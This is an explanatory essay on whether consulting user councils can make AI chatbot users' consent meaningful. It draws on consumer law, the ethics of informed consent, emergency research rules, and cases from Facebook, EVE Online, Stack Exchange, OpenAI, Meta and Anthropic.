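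**A public promise** can become enforceable through consumer protection law. If a developer advertises that it consults its user council before every major change and then does not, it may be deceiving its customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could bring a case. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an earlier order on privacy. Users cannot sue under the FTC Act, though some state laws allow them to. In the European Union, consumer organisations can ask a court to stop misleading practices, which can include breaking a firm and verifiable commitment in a code of conduct. A promise to "strive" to consult would be neither firm nor verifiable. The main weakness of this route is that a developer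 can withdraw its promise before the next difficult decision.

A statute is the strongest of the four. A well-drafted contract comes second, and a developer that wanted to bind itself could sign one now.

### When does it pay to skip consultation?

Breaking an enforceable duty can still carry little penalty. Disputes in France have continued despite the rulings. On 30 September 2026, a union at RATP, the Paris transport operator, accused management of deploying AI without consulting staff representatives, according to ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026).

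A company that cares only about money will skip consultation when the gain from speed and secrecy is greater than the expected cost of being caught:

gain > chance of discovery × (sanction + lost trust)

Suppose, using invented figures, that consulting the council would delay the medication change by six weeks, and that each week is worth €500,000 to the developer. Skipping the consultation then gains the developer €3 million. There is a 40% chance that the council or a journalist finds out, in which case cancelled subscriptions cost the developer €1 million.

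| What happens after discovery | Total cost if discovered | Expected cost at 40% | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer pays €5,000 in damages | €1.005 million | €0.402 million | Skip |
| A court suspends the change, and the developer ignores the order and pays €1,000 a day for 90 days | €1.09 million | €0.436 million | Skip |
| A court suspends the change for six weeks, and the developer obeys | €8 million | €3.2 million | Consult |

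The €8 million consists of €3 million for the six lost weeks, €4 million to restore the old version and relaunch the new one, and €1 million in lost trust. If the developer faced damages of €5,000, it would skip the consultation even if it were certain to be caught. If it faced a suspension and obeyed it, it would consult whenever the chance of discovery was above 37.5%. At a 40% chance, a fine would have to exceed €6.5 million to have the same effect.

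The daily penalty therefore matters as much as the suspension. Even the €50,000 a day that MetLife's works council asked for comes to €350,000 a week, less than the €500,000 that a week is worth to this developer. For a large AI company, judges would have to set penalties far above those in the French cases.

Most of the deterrent comes from the cost of undoing the change. A six-week suspension only cancels the six weeks the developer gained, and only if someone discovers the change. If the developer had made the change by editing a system prompt, which it can reverse in minutes at almost no cost, the expected cost would fall to €1.6 million and skipping consultation would be profitable again. The law would also need a large fine for such changes. Secrecy weakens the deterrent even more. If the chance of discovery is 5%, as it might be for a decision about internal use, the suspension has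 an expected cost of only €400,000, and a fine would have to exceed €59 million to deter the developer.

A judge should be able to leave an urgent safety fix in place while the consultation runs. Suspension helps only while the decision is reversible. Loiseau argues in the CMS article that judges should suspend a tool only if the company can still act on the advice it receives. A developer can restore the old version of a hosted chatbot, but a court cannot recall copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them for download.

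## Whether consultation can make consent meaningful

Suppose a court orders the developer in the medication example to consult its user council, and the developer does so properly. It explains the restriction, waits three weeks, reads the council's critical report and launches the restriction anyway. It announces the change to users as "agreed with our user council on your behalf".

The claim matters because consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows the philosopher Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic" because it turns a trespass into a dinner party. People who have consented also have less ground for complaint. If consulting a council of thirty people counted as consent, it could weaken the grounds for complaint of everyone who uses the chatbot.

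### What valid consent requires

Medical ethics has the most detailed account of consent, since much of what doctors do would be assault without consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, valid consent is informed, voluntary and given by someone capable of making the decision.

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, distinguish two meanings of "informed consent". In the first, a person gives informed consent by intentionally authorising somebody to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. In the second, informed consent is whatever an institution's rules count as consent. They imagine a nineteen-year-old who donates a kidney to her injured twin in a state where patients must be twenty-one to consent to surgery. She has authorised the operation, but her consent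 has no effect under the rules. Users who click "I agree" are usually in the opposite position, because the law often treats the click as effective although few of them know what they have agreed to.

People can go along with something without authorising it. Faden and Beauchamp argue that a patient who merely submits to a doctor's orders, like a child who submits to a school principal's punishment, has not given permission.

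O'Neill, in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), doubts that the value of consent lies in autonomy, because timid and conventional choices deserve the same protection as independent ones. In her view, consent matters because it gives reasonable assurance that nobody has deceived or coerced the person. She proposes letting people get more information whenever they want it and withdraw their consent easily. Patients who can do both "have in effect a veto over what is done". They can't reverse some treatments, such as the removal of an appendix, but they can refuse further chemotherapy.

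O'Neill also argues that people consent to an action under a particular description, and that their consent does not extend to everything the description implies. Some parents of children who died at Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, had agreed to the removal of tissue and then learned that doctors had taken whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were right to say that they had never agreed to this. Similarly, a user who accepts "safer health answers" has not agreed to lose drug-interaction checks.

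Valid consent requires that a person has the relevant information, understands it, is free to refuse and can withdraw later. Philosophers disagree most about understanding. Faden and Beauchamp require it, while others think that a fair opportunity to understand is enough. On the more lenient view, users can validly consent to a change that the developer explained clearly even if they didn't read the explanation, but not to a change the developer never told them about.

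### Why clicking "I agree" falls short

Privacy lawyers have tested these conditions against the terms and notices that people accept online. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) argues that the law gives people rights over their data but leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits alone. They cannot do this well, because too many organisations hold their data and the harm often comes from combining pieces of data years later.

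Evidence also suggests that few people read the terms they agree to. Solove's 2024 article cites one study in which only one or two of every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, and another in which making people click an "I agree" box raised readership by 1%. Anyone who does read the terms can still only accept or refuse them. In a book excerpt published by TeachPrivacy, Solove admits that after 25 years in the field he does not know enough to make thoughtful privacy choices himself.

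*Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) argues that clearer notices would not make consent meaningful. It describes a "transparency paradox," in which a notice simple enough to read leaves out details that matter, while one that includes them would confuse even sophisticated users. Companies also find new uses for data after collecting it, and the original notice could not have described those uses.

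These arguments concern personal data, and Solove expressly limits his to that subject. Some apply to chatbots better than others. Most people use only a few chatbots, so the number of agreements is a smaller problem, but the lack of information is a bigger one. Terms that let a developer change its service at any time do not describe the changes, often because the developer has not thought of them yet. A user could read the terms in full and still not learn, for example, that the chatbot will stop discussing doses next spring.

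### The argument for consultation, step by step

Consultation looks like a natural remedy, since it takes place when there is a specific change to discuss. The argument runs as follows:

1. Users cannot consent to a decision that nobody has told them about.
2. Consultation tells users, or people who represent them, about the decision while it is still open.
3. Consultation also gives them influence over the decision.
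4. People who know about a decision and have had influence over it have meaningfully consented to it.
5. Consultation therefore makes users' consent meaningful.

It seems clear that people cannot consent to what nobody tells them, with a partial exception. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make all decisions about treatment. A user could similarly authorise a developer to change a chatbot as the developer sees fit, and terms that allow changes at any time appear to give that authorisation. But the user would have to understand that they were handing over this power and intend to do so, which is unlikely if they have not read the terms.

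Proper consultation informs the people consulted and gives them some influence. The argument that this makes consent meaningful has problems, because those people are usually a small group and they can influence a decision without agreeing to it.

#### Can a council consent for everybody else?

In Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person authorises something by using their own right or power to let somebody else act. A council member has no such right over other people's use of the chatbot, so thirty members can consent only for themselves.

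Barocas and Nissenbaum describe a similar problem with data. The American retailer Target studied the purchases of the few customers who used its baby shower registry, found shopping habits typical of pregnancy, and looked for those habits among its other customers. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" because what a few people willingly disclose reveals information about many others who never agreed. A council that accepted the medication restriction for all users would similarly impose its choice on users who depend on the drug checks and have never heard of the council.

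The best reply is that people often consent through others. A client can authorise a lawyer to accept a settlement, and union members can authorise officials to accept a pay deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that citizens delegate many decisions to elected representatives, and gives the case of a patient who would rather leave key decisions to a village elder. Users could likewise authorise a council to consent for them.

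A user's authorisation for a council to consent on their behalf would be valid if the user chose to give it, knew what kinds of change the council could accept, and could revoke it. If two million of a hundred million users signed up on those terms, the council could consent only for those two million. The developer could not extend this to everyone by naming the council as all users' representative in its terms of service, because users would not read that clause. Elections make a council more accountable, but people who did not vote have not authorised anything. Governments bind non-voters too, but doing so usually needs a justification other than consent.

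#### Is advice without a power to refuse a form of consent?

The developer in the example overruled its council, which a duty to consult allows. Asking people for their views is not the same as getting their permission if their refusal would change nothing.

A defender of the argument could answer that each user still has a veto over their own use, because consultation publicises the change, those who dislike it can cancel, and those who stay have agreed to it. Hearing of a change in advance does give people time to look for a substitute. But plain notice would give them the same time, so consultation is not what makes staying count as consent. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, also warns against treating inaction as agreement. People may fail to object because they have not noticed the change, because they are resigned to it or because objecting would leave them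 worse off.

Leaving is harder for people with no good alternative, and it is not obvious how much this matters for consent. A patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death can still validly agree to take it, so a lack of good options does not always make consent invalid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one proposed solution is that consent is invalid only when the offer itself unfairly reduces the person's options. On this view, a developer that removes the drug checks halfway through a subscriber's prepaid year would have a weaker case that the user's consent is valid than one that offers a new customer a service without them. For a monthly subscriber, it depends on whether they had any claim to the old version, which a theory of consent alone cannot settle.

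The developer could also give users a real choice by letting them keep the old version or turn the drug checks back on after a warning. Users who made that choice would be consenting for themselves. The council would have no part in that consent, though it might have persuaded the developer to offer the choice.

Many decisions can't be left to individual users. O'Neill notes that authorities cannot adjust water purity to personal choice, or seek informed consent for quarantine rules. Limits on a model's help with cyberattacks are similar, because a limit that applied only to people who agreed to it would protect nobody. Even when individual consent is possible, strictly requiring it can end a practice. *Privacy Beyond Consent* (2024) observes that companies have withdrawn several products because of the consent rules in biometric privacy laws, so the rules in effect limit what companies may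 do with data. A developer that needed every user's consent before each change would probably have to maintain old versions for years or make far fewer changes.

#### Do secret briefings inform anybody?

Developers have reasons to brief a council in confidence, such as fear of competitors or a safety flaw that others could exploit. But after a confidential briefing on the medication plan, only thirty users know about it.

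People who join a clinical trial consent to an arrangement in which an independent committee reviews interim results they do not see and can recommend stopping the trial. Chatbot users could likewise authorise a council to see confidential information and act on it, provided they knew what kinds of decision it would handle and could later find out what it had done. Without that authorisation, briefing a council in confidence may well lead to a better decision, but it does not make the users' own consent more meaningful.

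Open consultation can also fail to reach people. In 2012 Facebook held a user vote on whether to end its system of user votes. In *A Democracy called Facebook?*, Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos analysed 5,269 comments from that period and found complaints about a lack of notice. Some users had discovered Facebook's message only after the vote, in a spam folder or a little-used inbox.

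#### What about people who never use the product?

Some people affected by a chatbot never use it, such as a child whose parent asks about the right dose, or an elderly patient whose carer asks about their pills. Even if every user agrees to the risks, users cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. Adding pharmacists and patients' groups to a developer's council would bring more interests into the discussion, but the new members would have no more authority to consent for outsiders than the existing ones.

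Doctors cannot get everybody's consent either. They record a patient's family history without asking the relatives, and O'Neill concludes from such cases that consent cannot be necessary for all acceptable medical practice. In a 2001 article, O'Neill suggests seeking consent in two stages. The public first approves a system for collecting and using data, and individuals then give a more limited consent within it. Iceland used a process like this for a project linking health, genetic and family records, although critics objected to how it conducted the public stage.

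This suggests a more modest case for consultation, based on legitimacy instead of consent. People who consent give permission for something that would otherwise wrong them. A decision is legitimate when the decision-maker is entitled to make it for everyone, including those who object. Speed limits are legitimate although few drivers have agreed to them. Consultation can make a decision more legitimate, even without anyone's permission, by giving the decision-maker facts it lacked and making it answer objections. But governments that set speed limits also answer to voters and courts, so a company that relies on consultation alone has a much weaker claim to legitimacy.

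### Emergency research without individual consent

American medicine allows consultation in place of individual consent in some emergency research. Doctors testing treatments for severe bleeding or head injuries often cannot ask the patient, who may be unconscious, or reach the family in time. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II* (1996) therefore creates what the agency calls a "narrow exception" to individual consent. The exception covers life-threatening conditions for which the available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the research must offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit.

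The rule, section 50.24 of title 21 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), requires researchers to consult representatives of the communities where the trial will take place and from which the patients will come. Researchers must also publicly disclose the plan, its risks and its expected benefits beforehand, and the results afterwards. An independent committee must monitor the data. FDA's *Guidance for Institutional Review Boards, Clinical Investigators, and Sponsors* explains that the trial also needs the agency's written authorisation and the approval of an institutional review board, a committee that checks the ethics of research. The provisions on consultation and disclosure attracted more public comments than any other part of the proposal, according to FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*. Most commenters supported the idea, but some concluded that nobody could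 put it into practice.

Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* describes the result as "in essence the community 'consents'". The community does not literally consent, because it has no vote. The review board and the FDA make the decision, and researchers could enrol a driver from another state who crashed near the hospital and had never heard of the trial. ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, adds in *Best Practices for Handling Informed Consent in Emergency Medical Cases* (2024) that researchers must afterwards notify the patient or family and seek permission to continue. They would not need to ask if the community had already consented for the patient.

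LIMSWiki's *Informed consent* says the rule came to public attention through the dispute over PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories. Between 2004 and 2006, about 30 American trauma centres enrolled more than 700 badly injured patients without individual consent. Ambulance crews gave some of them PolyHeme and others salt water, the usual treatment before hospital. Few critics objected to this stage, since ambulances did not carry blood. But patients given PolyHeme kept receiving it for up to 12 hours in hospital, where donated blood was available.

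In an open letter to review boards in 2006, the bioethicists Ken Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson argued that the hospital stage broke the rule, because blood is a satisfactory treatment. Northfield and the FDA defended the design. The same year, the Wall Street Journal reported that 10 of 81 surgical patients given PolyHeme in an earlier trial had suffered heart attacks, compared with none of the 71 in the control group. Northfield had not published those results when the hospitals held their consultations, and it disputed that PolyHeme had caused the heart attacks. In the trauma trial, 13.4% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others, a difference that could have been due to chance. The FDA refused to approve the product in 2009.

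The consultations in the PolyHeme case did not settle whether the hospital stage was acceptable, and people who attended without knowing the earlier results could not have given informed consent even for themselves. The main ethical objection came from specialists who compared the protocol with the rule.

A later study by Dickert and colleagues (2014) surveyed 2,612 people who had taken part in such consultations at 12 American centres before a trial of a treatment for brain injury. Of these, 54% agreed that it was acceptable to run the trial without individual consent, and 71% would have accepted being enrolled themselves. People who had attended interactive events, such as meetings, were more favourable to the trial than those who had only received information (63% against 49%). They were also more likely to remember its possible benefits (61% against 45%), but less likely to remember its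 risks (56% against 69%). The researchers did not assign people to the events at random, so the format may not explain the differences, but the figures give little support to the idea that more discussion always brings people closer to informed consent. Since 29% did not say they would accept enrolment, the majority's approval could not count as everyone's.

The FDA rule is a poor precedent for a developer that wants to consult a council instead of asking its users. Researchers may skip individual consent because the patients are unconscious and a delay could kill them, whereas chatbot users are able to answer and the developer can message all of them. The rule is more useful as an example of combining consultation with other safeguards, including an outside body that can refuse permission and a duty to publish the results.

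### Free, prior and informed consent

Representatives have a much stronger claim to speak for a people that has its own government. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, uses the standard of free, prior and informed consent. This means a people agrees through its own institutions, without pressure, before the decision and with adequate information. Objections to the representatives' authority are therefore weaker than they are against a user council, and the dispute is mostly about whether the people may refuse.

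Article 10 of the Declaration forbids states to relocate Indigenous peoples without their consent. Article 19, on laws and administrative measures, is less clear about whether states need consent. A 1994 draft said that states "shall obtain" it, but the final version requires them to consult in good faith "in order to obtain" it. Article 32 uses similar words for mining and other projects on Indigenous land.

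On one reading, a state that sincerely seeks agreement has done its duty even if it fails to get it. When the United States endorsed the Declaration in 2010, it said it understood the standard to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, "but not necessarily the agreement of those leaders". Canada voted against the Declaration in 2007 partly because it feared giving Indigenous peoples a veto, which its Supreme Court had already rejected in *Haida Nation*.

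Many Indigenous organisations reply that consent without a right to say no is not consent. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights partly supported this view in 2007, when it ruled that Suriname had to obtain the Saramaka people's consent, not just consult them, for large projects with a major impact on their territory. James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, argued in 2009 that the Declaration does not give a general veto, but that a significant and direct impact creates a strong presumption against going ahead without consent.

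The critics are right about the word "consent", whatever the correct legal reading of Article 19. The drafters told states to consult in order to obtain consent, which would make no sense if consulting already produced it. The American reading may describe a fair procedure, but an Indigenous people that said no under it has not consented. Similarly, a user council that said no when consulted has not consented.

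### What consultation does add

Consultation can still improve users' own consent. If the developer publishes what it told the council and leaves users time to consider it before the launch, they have more of the information they need to decide whether to stay. Staying then comes much closer to agreement for people who have a decent alternative.

A council can also improve what users have to accept. Barocas and Nissenbaum point out that patients sign a consent form only after experts and review boards have examined the treatment or study, so the signature is "not the sole gatekeeper of welfare". Similarly, a council that wins an exception for people with several prescriptions protects even the users who never read an announcement. Because it protects them by changing the product, it doesn't need the authority to consent for anyone.

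The partial consent that results should give the developer only limited permission. Solove proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", somewhere between full consent and none. A company that relies on murky consent would have to obtain it properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests first and avoid unreasonable risks. Under the same duties, a chatbot developer could not use the council's approval as a defence if the medication restriction caused harm the developer should have foreseen.

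The developer in the example should therefore rewrite its announcement. It can truthfully say that it consulted the user council and that the council opposed the restriction, and it can explain why it went ahead. Saying that the council agreed would be false. Even if the council had agreed, the developer could claim agreement only on behalf of users who had authorised the council to agree for them.

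## Who speaks for users: votes, elected councils and citizen panels

The thirty-member council in the medication example doesn't need anyone's authorisation to give advice. But its advice is only as good as its members' understanding of what other users need, which depends heavily on how they were chosen. A developer can ask all its users to vote, let them elect representatives, or draw a sample of them. Companies have tried all three methods and heard from very different people with each.

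### Facebook's votes, 2009 to 2012

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms so that it could keep using people's information after they left the site. Users protested, and the company backed down and offered them a say in future terms. Facebook (2009) promised notice of each proposed change, a comment period and, in some cases, a vote that would bind the company if more than 30% of active users took part. Engelmann and colleagues explain that, in practice, a proposal went to a vote if it attracted 7,000 comments, and users then had seven days to vote through an app.

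If turnout passed the 30% threshold, Facebook had to follow the result, a much stronger duty than consultation. But the scheme excluded decisions about Facebook's products. An AI developer that copied the rules would let users vote on its terms of service but not on how its chatbot behaves.

Facebook held three votes. ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009) reported the outcome of the first, and the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives the outcome of the second. Elliot Schrage, the company's head of communications and public policy, announced the third in *Our Site Governance Vote*. The turnout and the number of votes needed can be calculated from these sources' figures and the number of active users.

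| Vote | Active users | Votes needed to bind Facebook | Votes cast | Turnout | Voters' choice | Facebook's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | 200 million | 60 million | Over 600,000 | 0.3% | 74% for the new documents | Adopted the new documents |
| June 2012 | Over 900 million | Over 270 million | 342,632 | 0.04% | 87% for the existing documents | Adopted the new documents |
| December 2012 | 1.06 billion | 318 million | 668,872 | 0.06% | 88% for the existing documents | Adopted the new documents |

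In Facebook's last vote, 589,141 people wanted to keep the existing documents and lost. Turnout would have had to be about 475 times as high to bind the company. As Facebook gained users, the threshold rose from 60 million votes to a number close to the population of the United States. Because the rule set a minimum turnout, the size of the majority made no difference. Even if 300 million people had voted and all of them had rejected the changes, the result would still have been advisory.

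None of the three votes was binding, so Facebook broke no promise, but it followed only the one it won and overruled the other two. After the first vote, its general counsel said the company would consider a lower threshold, according to Associated Press' *Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall* (2009). Three years later the threshold was still 30%, and Schrage, in *The Facebook Site Governance Vote*, acknowledged that the process had not changed since 2009.

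The comment trigger also caused problems. Only two of the eleven proposals that needed 7,000 comments got them. One was the June 2012 proposal, for which the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had set up a website to mobilise commenters. That November, Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, complained that the trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, and proposed to abolish voting. His complaint was fair, since many of the comments were copied and pasted, but Facebook had chosen to count comments and could have counted signatures on a petition instead. In December, users therefore voted on whether to keep voting. Facebook combined that question with new message filters and the use of Instagram data, so users could only accept or reject the whole package.

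The comments may have achieved more than the votes. Schrage wrote in June 2012 that Facebook had processed over 150,000 comments since 2009 and made dozens of substantive changes in response. In December he credited comments and talks with regulators for clearer wording about sharing data with affiliated companies. Engelmann and colleagues think comments had little or no influence on the decisions themselves. Both accounts can be true if the comments mostly improved the wording.

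There is still a good case for mass votes. Every user can take part, and the company can't choose an electorate that suits it. The low turnout was also partly Facebook's fault. Engelmann and colleagues cite an experiment on 61 million users in which Facebook's messages measurably raised turnout at the 2010 congressional elections, and they note that the company did nothing comparable for its own votes. (Schrage says Facebook made substantial efforts, through emails and news feeds.) A chatbot developer could put the question to everyone who opens the app. It could also drop the turnout rule and count objections instead. A million objections, for example, might oblige the developer to delay a change and answer the critics in writing. The vote would then have some effect even if hundreds of millions of people didn't take part.

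### Why a thousand people can be better evidence than a million

Facebook users decided for themselves whether to take part in the December vote, so the result can't show that most users wanted to keep the old documents.

Pollsters avoid the problem by picking people at random. The likely error of a random sample is then easy to calculate:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who hold an opinion and n is the size of the sample. The factor 1.96 makes the margin wide enough to cover the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split (p = 0.5), and with 1,000 people it is then 3.1 percentage points. The total number of users does not appear in the formula, because a sample of 1,000 measures the opinion of a billion people about as well as that of a million.

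The margin-of-error formula assumes that everyone had the same chance of being sampled. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 30% of whom oppose a planned change, and the developer holds an open vote. People angry about a change are more likely to vote on it than people who don't mind, so say 2.7% of the opponents vote and only 0.27% of the others. About 810,000 opponents and 190,000 others vote, making the result 81% against the change. The formula gives a margin of 0.1 points for a million votes, but the result is 51 points from the truth, and another million votes split the same way would not bring it any closer.

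In Facebook's last vote, about 7.4 people chose the existing documents for each one who accepted the changes. If opponents were 7.4 times as likely to vote as supporters, users as a whole were evenly divided. Nobody knows the real turnout ratio, and most users probably had no opinion. The vote did establish that 589,141 people objected strongly enough to find the app and use it. A company should want to know that too, but it measures protest rather than general opinion.

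Random selection is difficult because people can decline. If a developer invites 20,000 randomly chosen users and 1,000 reply, those 1,000 are still volunteers, though a less extreme group than people who seek out a vote. Unlike ordinary pollsters, developers know how often each account uses the product, so they can check whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't and correct for some of the difference.

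### The elected council of EVE Online

Elected representatives have more time to study a proposal than voters or survey respondents do. The best-documented example comes from EVE Online, a computer game set in space that the Icelandic company CCP Games launched in 2003. Its players form large alliances that fight over territory. CCP first tried a player council whose members it selected itself, then gave it up. Since 2008, players have elected the Council of Stellar Management. In its launch notice, *The Council of Stellar Management*, CCP stressed that the council would have no "formal power" and would only advise.

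The council gets good access. Under CCP Games' *CSM Whitepaper*, which the company has since retired, members met staff every week, followed development plans in CCP's internal software and attended summits of up to five days in Reykjavik. In return, they had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and CCP could dismiss a member for a single material breach of it. CCP's later page *The Council of Stellar Management*, which has the same title as the launch notice, describes a council of ten elected members and two whom CCP picks from the top twenty candidates. CCP can still dismiss members, so it has some control over who sits on the council that is supposed to question it.

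Turnout is far higher than at Facebook. CCP Games' *CSM 7* reports 59,109 votes in the record election, a turnout of 16.63%, and the company's *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025) reports 49,870 voters in November 2025, the second-highest number so far. These figures somewhat overstate how many people voted, at least under the old rules, which gave players one vote per active account.

Part of the turnout comes from alliances organising their members to vote. Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in* (2011) reports that the big alliances won several seats in the 2011 election through disciplined voting. The Nosy Gamer (2021), a player's blog, found that nine lists of candidates, eight of them from the major alliances, made up 34.8% of the votes that year. Players have ranked the candidates since 2013, which limits the blocs' advantage. A candidate for one of ten seats needs roughly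 9% of the votes, so blocs with 35% between them can expect three or four seats, whereas under a simpler system they might have won nearly all ten. Players outside the alliances still have a harder time getting elected.

The council faced its hardest test in June 2011. CCP had opened a shop for virtual goods where a monocle for a player's character cost $70, according to Ten Ton Hammer's *CCP Reaches an Accord with EVE Online's CSM* (2011). Then a leaked company newsletter suggested that CCP might also sell ammunition, which would let people pay to win. MCV's *Eve Online uproar went too far, says company CEO Hilmar Pétursson* reports that players threatened to cancel nearly 6,000 subscriptions, worth up to $1 million a year. Thousands of players also protested inside the game. CCP called the council to Iceland for an emergency meeting.

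*Accord reached at CCP's special summit* (CCP Navigator, 2011) contains the statements both sides issued afterwards. CCP said that it would sell only decorative items, promised to keep showing the council its plans for virtual goods, and agreed to bring back "ship spinning". Players had been able to rotate their parked spaceships on the screen until an update removed the feature, and CCP admitted that it had not understood how attached to it they were. Executives would not have learned this from sales figures, and a user council is meant to tell them such things.

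It's hard to separate the council's influence from that of the threatened cancellations, but probably the cancellations got CCP to call the meeting and the council then shaped what CCP conceded. The council had already existed for three years and had not prevented the crisis. In its statement, it said that members were "shocked and appalled to discover" how badly CCP had planned the shop, which suggests that they had not seen the details beforehand.

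Confidentiality limited what the agreement could achieve. The council had seen CCP's business plans and assured players that nothing in them gave paying customers an unfair advantage, but players could not check this themselves. The minutes might have helped, but they came out ten weeks later because CCP and the council both had to approve them (CCP Xhagen, 2011, *CSM Special Summit*). Subscriptions fell that summer and autumn, which CCP Games' *CCP Focuses on the EVE Universe* blamed on the company's own mistakes and poor communication. In October the chief executive apologised to players (Orland, 2011, *CCP Apologizes For Drastic EVE Online Changes*).

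### The Stack Exchange strike

People who do work that a company needs can bargain as well as advise. Stack Exchange runs Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and many smaller sites. Volunteers, most of them elected, moderate the sites. At the end of May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing posts in nearly all cases where they merely suspected that AI had written them. It argued that nobody could detect such text reliably and that moderators were suspending people who had written their own answers.

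In an open letter of 5 June, the moderators and their supporters replied that the policy would let wrong answers spread. They also complained that the company had given moderators private instructions that differed substantially from the published policy, and many of them stopped work.

The strike lasted about two months. After negotiating with the strikers' representatives, the company agreed to let moderators act against AI-written posts again, using indicators the two sides had discussed. It also promised to keep publishing regular copies of the sites' content, which it had stopped doing that spring, and to listen to moderators before changing moderation policy. The last promise is close to a consultation right, and the moderators got it because the company could not easily replace their unpaid work.

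They had no obvious way to enforce it, though. In July 2024 the company moved the copies of the content to its own website and made people who downloaded them promise not to train language models on them. Many contributors objected, but the company went ahead. Chatbot users would have less leverage, since few of them do work the developer depends on. Subscribers can cancel, as the EVE players threatened to do, but most ChatGPT users don't pay for a subscription.

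### OpenAI asks a thousand people

A developer can ask people for their views before they are angry. In 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained their rankings. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

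OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, some of which an AI model drafted and tested, and put them through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, lists some of the outcomes. One adopted amendment makes clear that OpenAI's models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored to narrower audiences, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI adopted neither change at the time, citing the danger of targeting voters individually on a huge scale and the need for more research and better safeguards for erotica.

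These decisions may well have been sensible. OpenAI points out that participants judged each answer by itself and never had to weigh erotica against the safety of children. But the result resembles the consultation in Haringey, where residents improved the details of a scheme and the council kept the main choice for itself. By the test in the disability survey case, OpenAI was gathering information and not consulting, because it put no proposal to the participants. It also did not ask them afterwards whether the amendments matched what they had meant. OpenAI's later *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) confirms that the company's own staff approve the final text.

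The results are also less precise than the figure of 1,000 suggests. Participants had to be able to read English, so they were not a random sample of the 19 countries, and they did not all answer the same questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which published the data, reports that an average of about 17 people dealt with each prompt. Even a random sample of 17 has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points. The data can reveal broad patterns across hundreds of prompts, but they are a poor guide to what people think of any one prompt.

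Averages can also hide a lot of disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues built a scoring system from the participants' own criteria for a good answer and used it to predict which of two new answers a person would prefer. It was right a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People would still want different things if the sample were larger. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* collected 233,319 comparisons of answers from people in five countries to help developers serve people whose preferences differ. Such data can improve a model, but choosing between two answers doesn't let people object to a developer's plans.

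### Panels that deliberate

Unlike a survey, which collects first reactions, a citizen panel gives participants information and time for discussion, in the hope of finding out what people would think if they had considered the question properly. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held such a panel, which Meta calls a community forum, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read briefing papers on AI chatbots, discussed them in small online groups, questioned experts, and filled in the same questionnaire before and after. Majorities were willing to let chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers, provided people knew about it. Meta had chosen the subject and was not bound by the conclusions.

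Earlier the same year, Anthropic and a non-profit called the Collective Intelligence Project had asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting "constitution", its term for a document that sets out a model's values. The experiment showed that a developer could turn public input into a working model, but the public's constitution never replaced Anthropic's own. Its most visible influence came in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution of Claude 3.

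Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes tying federal contracts to a citizen panel's decisions. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of training in how AI works. It would select three constitutions from a pool submitted by AI developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected at least 100,000 signatures. A developer that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would test how models trained on each constitution perform and could call the council back if advances in the technology made its choices outdated.

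Frazier's plan would not require every developer to follow the council, since a developer could give up federal contracts and write its own rules. He expects few to do so, and he expects large companies to come to prefer models that meet the same standard. The plan is a clever way to give a panel's decision force without a law that dictates how private chatbots behave. The pressure would be weakest on a developer that sells mainly to consumers or abroad.

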